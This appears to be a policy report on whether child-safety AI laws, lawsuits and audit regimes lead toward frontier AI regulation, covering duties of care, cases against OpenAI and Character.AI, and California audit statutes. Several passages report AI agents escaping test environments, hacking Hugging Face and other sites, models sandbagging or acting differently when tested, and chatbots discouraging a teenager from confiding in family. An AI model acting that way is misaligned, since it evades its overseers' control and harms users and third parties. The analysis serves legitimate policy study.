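| Whom it protects | Children using the service | Minors on the platform | The public | The public |
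| Which harms | Listed kinds of content | Listed harms to which a design feature contributes | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, by listed routes | "Catastrophic risks", no published definition |
| How much care | Proportionate measures; following Ofcom's codes is enough | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, partly by comparison with other developers | Reasonable steps, no published definition |
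| Who judges | Ofcom, then the courts | Federal Trade Commission, then the courts | Attorney general, then the courts | Commerce secretary, then the courts |
| When | Assessment before major design changes | Mostly once the feature is in use | Before training and release, with most fines only after harm or imminent risk | Before release, if the government uses its power to block |

### Did anyone borrow it?

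When lawmakers borrow an idea, there is usually evidence of it. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 took its name and much of its approach from a British code on children's data, and its text includes a statement that businesses may look to that code for guidance. Woods and Perrin's influence on the Online Safety Act is just as clear. There is much less evidence that the duty of care spread from children's online safety to catastrophic risk.

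The best American example of the duty of care extending from child safety to AI comes from Senator Blackburn, one of KOSA's original sponsors. In March 2026 the senator released a draft of nearly 300 pages, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which includes KOSA. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) argued that makers of aeroplanes and coffee pots already owe their customers a duty of care, that social media companies are the exception, and that AI has made the problem worse. KOSA's wording carried over to AI as well. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) summarises the KOSA part as a duty to "prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors". Blackburn's office summarises the duty on AI developers as one to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users".

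Blackburn, a sponsor of KOSA, extended that bill's central duty to AI in general, but only to protect users. For catastrophic risk, her draft doesn't rely on that duty. A separate section would instead require large frontier developers to write protocols and publish transparency reports, much as SB 53 does. According to the National Law Review, they would also report to the Department of Homeland Security.

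Blumenthal, KOSA's other original sponsor, also chose a different approach. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were pressing for a vote on a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Their letter to congressional leaders cited rogue AI agents and, in the passages Solender quoted, did not base its case on children.

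The Senate draft applies a duty of care to catastrophic risk, and some of the people involved also supported KOSA. Ted Cruz, one of the three negotiators, chairs the Commerce Committee, which had approved KOSA unanimously five weeks before the first reports of the draft. According to Stan, Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the AI bill before the August recess to focus on child safety. These senators certainly knew the phrase "duty of care", but no report on the draft describes anyone citing KOSA or copying its text. The shared phrase is weak evidence of a link, since every American law student learns it in the first year.

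SB 1047's history also points to negligence law as the source of the frontier duty. Early versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and the August 2024 amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply to drivers and surgeons. Children's law and frontier law may both be drawing on negligence, in which case legislators could have written the frontier duty without KOSA. A frontier bill in Congress that used KOSA's more distinctive language, such as its test of whether a "design feature" contributed to the harm, would be much better evidence of borrowing.

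### What a regulator could check

A shared phrase like "duty of care" is useful only if someone can tell when a company has broken that duty. For harms to children, this is often possible. Suppose a regulator sets up 1,000 test accounts that appear to belong to 13-year-olds and finds that a video app shows self-harm material to 80 of them within an hour. The company changes its feed, and in the next test the number falls to 20. The regulator knows the change helped and can ask what it cost. If a real child is hurt, investigators can check the account's history to see what the app showed.

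Now suppose the regulator wants to know whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. Specialists can try to extract instructions and compare the answers with what they could find in a library. A single success shows that the safeguard has failed, but a run of failures is harder to interpret. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 under the usual statistical bound (about three divided by the number of attempts), which assumes that the testers behave like real attackers. That rate would be excellent for the video app, but a single success with a nerve agent might be enough to kill thousands of people.

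The regulator can't run Woods and Perrin's cycle by counting deaths either, because the number of people killed by AI-designed nerve agents was zero before the safeguard and would still be zero after it.

American courts sometimes judge whether a company took reasonable care by a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than P × L, where L is the size of the loss and P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss. A developer should therefore pay for a $10 million safeguard against a $1 billion disaster if the safeguard cuts the probability of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Past records help in estimating P for car crashes or self-harm. For an unprecedented disaster, one expert may put P at 5% and another at 0.05%, so the formula would require the safeguard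 on the first estimate but not on the second. The British test favours safety more, because it excuses the developer only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a court set that threshold at ten times the expected benefit, the cut-off would fall to 0.1 percentage points, but the second expert's estimate would still be too low to require the safeguard.

The potential victims are also different. KOSA protects minors on a platform and Blackburn's duty protects users, but few of the people killed by an engineered virus would be customers of the company whose model helped design it. Woods and Perrin's version would cover these victims better because it extends to people who never used the service. It follows a section of the 1974 Act that protects people outside the workforce.

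The contrast is not absolute. Woods and Perrin conceded that research often shows only a correlation between social media and harm, so they relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act on emerging evidence before the science is certain. And frontier AI has begun to produce near misses. A regulator could count how often agents get out of test environments, as OpenAI's did before they hacked Hugging Face, and check whether the number falls. That would restore something like the pollution cycle for loss of control, but it would do little for biological weapons, where a regulator may see no near misses.

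British workplace law has dealt with rare disasters for decades, and it does not leave them to the general duty. Where risks are very great, as at large chemical plants, specific regulations set out what a company must do, and some activities need official consent in advance. These rules come partly from European law, since Britain's 1999 regulations on major accidents implemented a European directive, but they could rely on an inspectorate that the 1974 Act had created. The Senate draft's power to block a release is closer to this consent regime than to anything in KOSA.

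### Vagueness and lawful speech

Critics of duties of care think companies cannot know what the law requires and will therefore remove too much content. CSMaP called risk-based regulation, in which companies test their products and show how they reduce foreseeable harms, "underspecified" and possibly hard to enforce, and worried that it might chill speech. A platform that might be liable for eating disorders has a reason to hide recovery forums along with material that encourages starvation. In 2024 a federal appeals court raised a similar concern when it kept part of California's design-code law on hold. That part required companies to assess whether children might see harmful content, and the judges thought this would push companies to censor it.

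The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected to Blackburn's plan on commercial grounds, calling part of it "a massive invitation to sue everyone" and saying only giant companies could afford the lawsuits.

Carnegie UK's *Tackling Online Harm and the Online Safety Bill* (2024) replied that a duty of care requires companies to run safer systems without having the government regulate individual posts. This answer works well for autoplay but less well for a recommendation feed, because the only way to make a feed safer may be to show less of some kinds of speech.

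To address concerns about vagueness, Woods and Perrin cited a review of British health and safety law, in which respondents overwhelmingly supported the "reasonably practicable" test because it let them match precautions to risks. The review blamed the remaining problems on businesses that misunderstood the rules. But those businesses had decades of court decisions and official guidance, which a frontier developer would not have. Courts might not settle what "reasonable" means for frontier AI until after a catastrophe.

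The speech objection is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because very little lawful expression depends on a chatbot explaining how to culture a pathogen for release. Some over-removal would still happen, since a nervous developer might make its model refuse ordinary questions from biology students, but the loss is smaller and easier to justify. Reason's worry about lawsuits also applies less to the Senate draft, because the reports describe enforcement by the commerce secretary and mention no right for private individuals to sue.

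Vagueness remains the harder problem, and the most developed alternative to an open-ended duty came from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan in which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. A committee aide suggested that national security experts should test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside firms could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Developers would then know which tests they had to pass. Like Ofcom's codes, however, the standards would cover only the dangers their drafters had thought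 of. Cantwell's framework would have the agency update the standards as risks change, but it has no legislative text and leaves the penalties to later negotiation.

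## Lawsuits over harmed users and their reach to frontier development

An injured person can sue an AI company for negligence even if no legislature has written a duty of care for AI. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over her son's death. By November 2026 state officials and nonprofits were using some of the same legal theories to ask judges to stop companies from developing new models.

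### What the parents of a harmed child must prove

If a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the parents can sue the company for negligence, which requires showing that it was careless. They can also sue under strict product liability, which requires showing that the product was defective, even if the company was careful.

Strict liability applies only to products, so a chatbot company will argue that it provides a service or publishes ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eaten poisonous ones. The court held that although the physical book was a product, the information in it was not. The company would like courts to treat its software the same way as that information.

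Next, the parents must show that the product was defective. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The parents might point to a safer design, such as a chatbot that ends a conversation about self-harm and refers the user to a crisis line. They can also claim failure to warn if the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users.

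The harm must be of a general kind that the company could have foreseen, even if it could not have foreseen the particular death. Causation is often harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and a death. Courts make exceptions, but the company will point to other problems in the teenager's life.

### Garcia and Raine

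Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Setzer had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from a television series. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, their former employer.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Such a claim matters for frontier developers because it can reach the company that supplied the underlying model, while California's chatbot laws bind the company that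 offers the chatbot.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested Conway's reasoning. Settlements are a general weakness of this route to regulation, because a company that fears a damaging precedent can settle to avoid it.

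In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, replying that Adam had broken its terms of use, had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. The case was then heading for a jury trial. By October 2026 dozens of private suits were pending against OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

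Raine comes closer to frontier development than Garcia. The parents allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to release it before a Google product. Besides damages, they want the court to order age verification, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. A jury would have to consider how a frontier company tests a model before release, and the family's lawyers can demand internal documents about this testing. But the jury would focus on whether the tests missed a danger to vulnerable users, and would learn little about whether the model could help users with weapons.

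### Violence against people who never used the chatbot

Some plaintiffs are suing over the deaths of people who weren't users. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and himself in Connecticut that August, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. The Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) links to a report on another suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

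Product liability has protected bystanders since at least 1969, when the California Supreme Court held that people could sue the manufacturer of a defective car that had crashed into theirs. The same principle could cover people killed by an engineered virus.

Plaintiffs would have difficulty holding a developer liable for a killing its model assisted, because somebody else committed the crime. A deliberate killing usually breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. Frontier developers would struggle to deny that they could have foreseen one, because they publish assessments of whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to do so. Plaintiffs would still have to show that the model's help made a difference.

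It is harder to argue that a company should have warned the police. American law generally imposes no duty to control a dangerous person, or to warn others, without a special relationship. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens. People also confide in chatbots, and a chatbot company can scan their messages for danger, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge case, but it has far more users than a therapist has patients. If one user in a million is planning an attack and its scans wrongly flag one innocent user in a thousand, the company will report about a thousand innocent people for each attacker.

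Such a duty could also cover a user who seeks help with a pathogen, but it would not cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without anyone asking it to.

### Florida's case grows

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) describes an 83-page complaint that recounts the rollout of ChatGPT alongside tragedies in which people had used it, including the Florida State shooting. The suit relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state also claims product liability, negligence and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public health or safety).

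The remedies Florida sought in June concerned ChatGPT as a consumer product. They included limits on collecting children's data and an order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for much more in a new motion, which sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The injunction would also bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. The motion relied partly on the Hugging Face hack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health site (Walker and Lotz, *Florida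 asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). It was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

In under four months, a case about children and misleading marketing became a request to restrain frontier development. This is the best example so far of the stepping-stone process in the courts, but it did not involve a new harm-specific AI law. Uthmeier relied on general consumer law and, for the children's data, on a federal privacy statute from 1998. The change since June was the run of rogue-agent incidents, which Florida could raise in its open child-safety suit.

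The remedy is a poor fit for the claim that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT. If it did, the obvious order is to correct the marketing, since no one has been misled by a model that doesn't exist yet. Public nuisance is a better legal basis because courts can order a defendant to stop endangering the public, but Florida would still have to connect future models to a danger in Florida. Its lawyers argue that their request is unusual because "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it".

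OpenAI replied that AI policy should cover the whole industry and pointed to its pause in training its most capable models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the pause to 25 September, three days before Uthmeier filed the motion, so the motion did not cause it. OpenAI has since said the pause ended on 1 October.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October made a similar request. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that most of their allegations concern a chatbot designed to be too agreeable, but that some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so a judge who granted the request might in effect be banning these models. AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable" standard had a similar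 problem.

The eight states that sued OpenAI were following a route that had worked against social media. They sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Their coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general that joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

### A suit to halt frontier development

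On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new frontier models.

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and allows injunctions but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also allege a public nuisance.

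Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with OpenAI's escaped agents rather than harmed children. It then quotes executives' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The complaint's link to child safety comes more from its plaintiffs, one of which, Heat Initiative, campaigns for children's safety online.

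Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property to sue under this law. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement.

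The nonprofits might not win. The companies could argue that California has already chosen how to regulate frontier development, through SB 53, and that a judge shouldn't replace a disclosure law with a ban. The nonprofits could reply that under California precedent a statute protects a business practice only if it permits that practice, and that SB 53 never expressly permits anyone to build a dangerous model. If the companies won that argument, a weak frontier law would have helped to block a stronger remedy. Bot Mutiny found no ruling, and no response from any defendant, by 13 November.

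People can also sue AI companies for slowing down. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed class action by four subscribers who allege that AI companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

| Suit | Legal hook | Remedy sought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Product liability, negligence, consumer protection | Damages and safety changes | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss; settled in January 2026 |
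| Raine | Product liability, negligence, unfair practices | Damages, age checks, parental controls, audits | OpenAI denies liability |
| Adams estate | Product liability, negligence | Damages and safeguards | Allegations only |
| Florida | Consumer protection, product liability, negligence, nuisance | Penalties, protections for children, no new models without independent guardrails | Injunction motion pending in mid-November 2026 |
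| Eight states | Consumer protection | Penalties, damages, product changes, limits on self-improving models | Filed in October 2026 |
| Nonprofits | Unfair practices, nuisance | Halt to frontier development | No ruling by 13 November 2026 |

Judge Conway let the case continue, accepting at that stage that a chatbot app can be a product and that its maker and a supplier can face claims over a user's death. The plaintiffs' further claims, from a duty to warn strangers to limits on developing new models, appear only in complaints and motions.

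### Does tort law already regulate AI?

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, includes negligence and product liability. Ball argues that it already regulates AI in part. A lawsuit brings bad publicity and legal costs, and it may expose embarrassing documents or end in an enormous award. Ball credits these pressures with OpenAI's age detection and parental controls.

The timing supports this. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, and two weeks later it announced a plan to estimate users' ages. But that month the Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California's legislature was passing SB 243. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate committee on the day OpenAI announced its age plan. The lawsuits probably mattered a great deal, partly because they gave legislators witnesses, but nobody can separate their effect from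 the threat of new laws.

Ball thinks tort isn't enough because some firms will ignore the incentive, and so supports a simple statute that requires everyone to adopt basic guardrails. Ball also says this kind of liability works best where the harm is tangible and usually physical.

A catastrophe would certainly cause physical harm, but liability is poorly suited to it for other reasons. Courts award damages after someone is hurt. Car makers learn from a steady stream of crashes and lawsuits, while an AI developer might face its first lawsuit over a biological weapon after thousands of deaths. Plaintiffs also have to connect their injury to a particular company. The Raines had their son's chat logs, but the victims of an epidemic might never learn who made the virus, let alone which model helped.

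The damage could also exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 0.1% annual risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't pay more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the cost to society, but the company would not buy it just to avoid lawsuits.

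Compulsory insurance might close part of this gap if insurers could cover the loss. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry together might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making tort law act earlier by having courts add punitive damages when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk. A hack by escaped AI agents might be a suitable case. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a hack that cost $1 million to clean up would normally produce less than $10 million in punitive damages. Congress could make claims easier to bring, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*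 reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to help injured people sue AI developers.

### How statutes strengthen the next lawsuit

Some harm-specific laws, such as SB 243, let injured people sue directly. Such laws can also make an ordinary negligence case easier to win. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and the breach caused the injury. The injury must be of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group it was meant to protect. Garcia pleaded this type of claim based on Florida's laws against the sexual solicitation of children.

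Suppose an operator has no suicide protocol and a user dies after a conversation that a protocol would have interrupted. The family can use the breach of SB 243 to show carelessness. If the same company's model helps someone make a nerve agent, the victims can't use SB 243 this way, because the legislature didn't pass it to prevent chemical attacks. A breach of SB 53 would fit their case much better.

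The Unfair Competition Law offers another connection because it lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other statutes. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let a private group use it against a supermarket chain accused of selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal statute on such sales gave the group no right to sue. Voters later tightened the rules on who can bring these claims. A child-safety group that met those rules might use a chatbot statute in the same way, but the injunction would presumably cover the chatbot rather than frontier development.

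Statutes can also help defendants. Obeying a statute doesn't prove that a company took reasonable care, but a jury can usually consider compliance as evidence. An operator that fully complied with SB 243 could tell jurors that it did everything the legislature required, and the family would then have to persuade them that a careful company would have done more.

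## Whether child-safety audits build the capacity to test frontier models

A company's claim that it obeyed the law is more convincing if an outsider has checked it. In September 2026 Newsom signed three laws about such checks. SB 1119, the child-safety law, requires outside audits of companion chatbots. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state recognise expert bodies that assess AI models. If auditors gained experience on chatbots and then moved on to frontier models, that would be a concrete way for child-safety laws to lead to frontier AI regulation.

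### Who may audit what

Under SB 1119, as posted on GovBuddy, an operator that lets children use its chatbot must arrange an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first offers the chatbot if that is later. It must repeat the audit every two years, and before any substantial modification that would increase the risk to children, according to its own risk assessment. The auditor reports on whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with SB 1119. The operator sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

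SB 1119 gives the auditor a right to the documents it reasonably needs, though the operator can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The bill doesn't mention access to the model, so an auditor could spend the whole audit reading about tests that the operator ran.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. One required annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). Another required the attorney general to write rules on auditors' eligibility, ethics and procedures, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The signed law contains neither requirement.

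Operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. SB 53 uses the same figure to define a large frontier developer, so the early audits will mainly cover companies such as OpenAI and Google, while many specialised companion apps will not yet be audited. This is an odd result for a law meant to protect children, but it helps the stepping-stone claim because the auditors will get to know companies that also train frontier models.

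CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. SB 1119 describes its audits in almost the same words, so child-safety auditors will have to register. An operator might argue otherwise, because AB 1405 exempts audits required by statutes that became operative before its "effective dates". But SB 1119 includes a fallback version of its audit section that would apply only if AB 1405 failed, which suggests that the legislature expected the two laws to work together.

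Registering proves little about an auditor's competence. To register, an auditor submits its name, any certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of its methods. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405's detailed independence rules bind only registered auditors, and the agency has until January 2029 to open the register. Operators that meet SB 1119's deadline will probably finish their first audits before then, in 2028. The fallback section had its own independence rules and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but the section that will apply has neither. Unless the register opens early, little beyond SB 1119's phrase "independent third-party auditor" will govern those first audits.

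SB 813 sets stricter requirements. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show they have the expertise to assess AI risks and must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The law covers any AI system or model, so a designated body could assess a frontier model. However, the law expressly does not require any developer to hire one.

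A child-safety auditor therefore has to register but doesn't need a designation. The same firm could seek a designation and assess frontier models, or check whether a developer complies with SB 53. But customers would be hard to find, because SB 53 requires no outside audit. Of these Californian laws, only SB 1119 guarantees auditors work.

Child-safety audits may contribute to frontier testing mainly by giving audit firms a steady income from chatbot work, which lets them keep staff whom they could later assign to frontier models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that AB 1405 and SB 813 were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". No company has yet had to undergo a child-safety audit under SB 1119, so nobody knows whether auditors will go on to test frontier models.

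### The audit idea started in frontier policy

California's frontier AI bill included an audit requirement before the state's child-safety bills did. SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The original version of AB 1064, which included safety audits for children's AI products, came a year later.

SB 813 also came from frontier AI policy. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the bill carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI, whose report also shaped SB 53. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. At that stage, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the signed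 version leaves the work to an existing agency.

Judging by the dates, the audit idea seems to have moved from frontier regulation to child safety, and it stayed compulsory only in child safety. One personal link runs in the other direction, since Bauer-Kahan wrote both AB 1064 and AB 1405. A supporter of the stepping-stone claim could plausibly argue that child safety preserved mandatory auditing after the frontier version failed, but a future frontier bill could just as easily copy SB 1047.

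### Car seats and conversations

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, who preferred the original AB 1064 to the "watered-down" version, told Stokel-Walker that testing an AI product before children use it was like testing a car seat, which nobody should use if the child flies through the car window. Weiss also thought that testing for harmful behaviour in this way would help address risks from weapons and loss of control.

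The comparison with car seats is a good argument for testing chatbots before release, but a test predicts a chatbot's later behavior less reliably than a car seat's. American car seats have to pass a simulated frontal crash at about 30 miles an hour, with limits on how far the dummy's head can move. A seat that passes will perform much the same in a similar crash next year. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, its maker may update it every few weeks, and some users will work hard to make it fail.

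If a chatbot gave a harmful reply to one in every 1,000 messages, it would score 99.9% on a single-message benchmark. Over a conversation of 300 messages, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, if the replies were independent. The failures probably cluster in the longest and most troubled conversations, which a single-message benchmark does not include.

The car-seat system is also less independent than Weiss's analogy suggests. American manufacturers certify their own seats, and the federal regulator tests samples. It can do that because it has published a standard crash test and pass mark, neither of which exists yet for chatbots.

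### Testing for harm to a child

SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from encouraging disordered eating. A tester checking for this is concerned with the risk to an ordinary teenager who isn't trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

Clinicians write 500 scenarios, including one in which a 14-year-old asks for a diet and later mentions not having eaten for two days. A second AI model plays the child for 20 exchanges. The tester runs each scenario ten times because the replies vary, which produces 5,000 conversations. The tester can run them all through an account registered to a child.

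Another model sorts the transcripts, and clinicians read a sample to check the sorting. Reading 500 transcripts at ten minutes each would take them about 83 hours. The whole exercise might cost tens of thousands of dollars, mostly for people's time.

Setting a pass mark is harder because SB 1119 doesn't say what failure rate is acceptable. The tester can still compare the chatbot with its previous version or with a competitor's, and can usually tell from a transcript whether a reply was harmful.

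### Testing for a dangerous capability

Now suppose auditors want to know whether a model would help a biology graduate grow a dangerous virus. The user is a determined adult who may disguise the request, split it into innocent-looking questions, or get hold of the model and remove its refusals.

Virologists break the project into stages and write tasks for each, such as working out why a cell culture keeps dying. The tester needs a version of the model without its usual refusals, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it declined to answer. The tester may also want to train the model further, as an attacker could. An ordinary customer account allows very little of this.

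A high score on written tasks doesn't prove that the model would make a difference in a laboratory. In a more convincing test, people with and without the model do the same practical work, using harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. That takes a laboratory, specialist supervision and probably months. The pass mark depends on how much extra help is too much, which SB 53 leaves the developer to decide.

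Child-safety audits and frontier-model tests use many of the same methods. Both need realistic scenarios, repeated runs, automated grading that humans check, and people who are good at getting around safeguards. Both can also give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. A chatbot might treat a simulated teenager better than it would a real one, while a frontier model might perform worse than it can.

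The subject knowledge hardly transfers, since a child psychologist can't judge advice on cell culture. Auditing chatbots also wouldn't teach a firm to run a secure laboratory, prevent the theft of a model that doesn't refuse requests, or contain an agent that tries to escape. The skills probably overlap most in testing for deception. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hide their use of it, and a team that learned to detect this in long conversations would be somewhat prepared to check whether an agent misleads its operator.

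SB 1119 does not guarantee that auditors will acquire even the shared skills, because it lets them review the operator's testing instead of doing their own. AB 1405 helps a little by requiring auditors to disclose material gaps in their access to evidence or systems. Legislators could use those disclosures to see how much testing the auditors were able to do.

### Britain removes a legal barrier

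Britain has gone further than California in one respect, by changing its criminal law to allow tests of whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images. Making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones, is a crime there, so before the change anyone who ran these tests risked committing an offence. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that most companies had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

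In November 2025 ministers proposed an amendment to let authorised organisations run the tests directly. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the power also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming.

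The amendment became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. The Act lets the secretary of state permit relevant organisations to do this testing, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but it doesn't authorise any tester itself. Testing also remains optional. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC wanted it to be mandatory.

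These tests resemble dangerous-capability tests more closely than SB 1119's audits do, because the tester tries to find out what a criminal could make the model produce and has to keep the results from leaking. A future law could use the same procedure of authorised testers, strict conditions and a defence for specified offences wherever testing a frontier model would otherwise be illegal. But the present defence covers only sexual offences, so it doesn't protect someone who makes a nerve agent to test a model's recipe.

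The British case is also evidence of capacity moving from frontier testing to child safety. AISI, which the government set up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI, is now helping to design the safeguards for child-abuse tests. It warns that pre-release checks can't fully prevent misuse, particularly when offenders can run and modify a model on their own computers. The same limit would apply to a biological weapons test on an open-weight model.

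### What a frontier investigation takes

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack gives some idea of the scale of frontier work. OpenAI let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data.

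Three people worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". The model use cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

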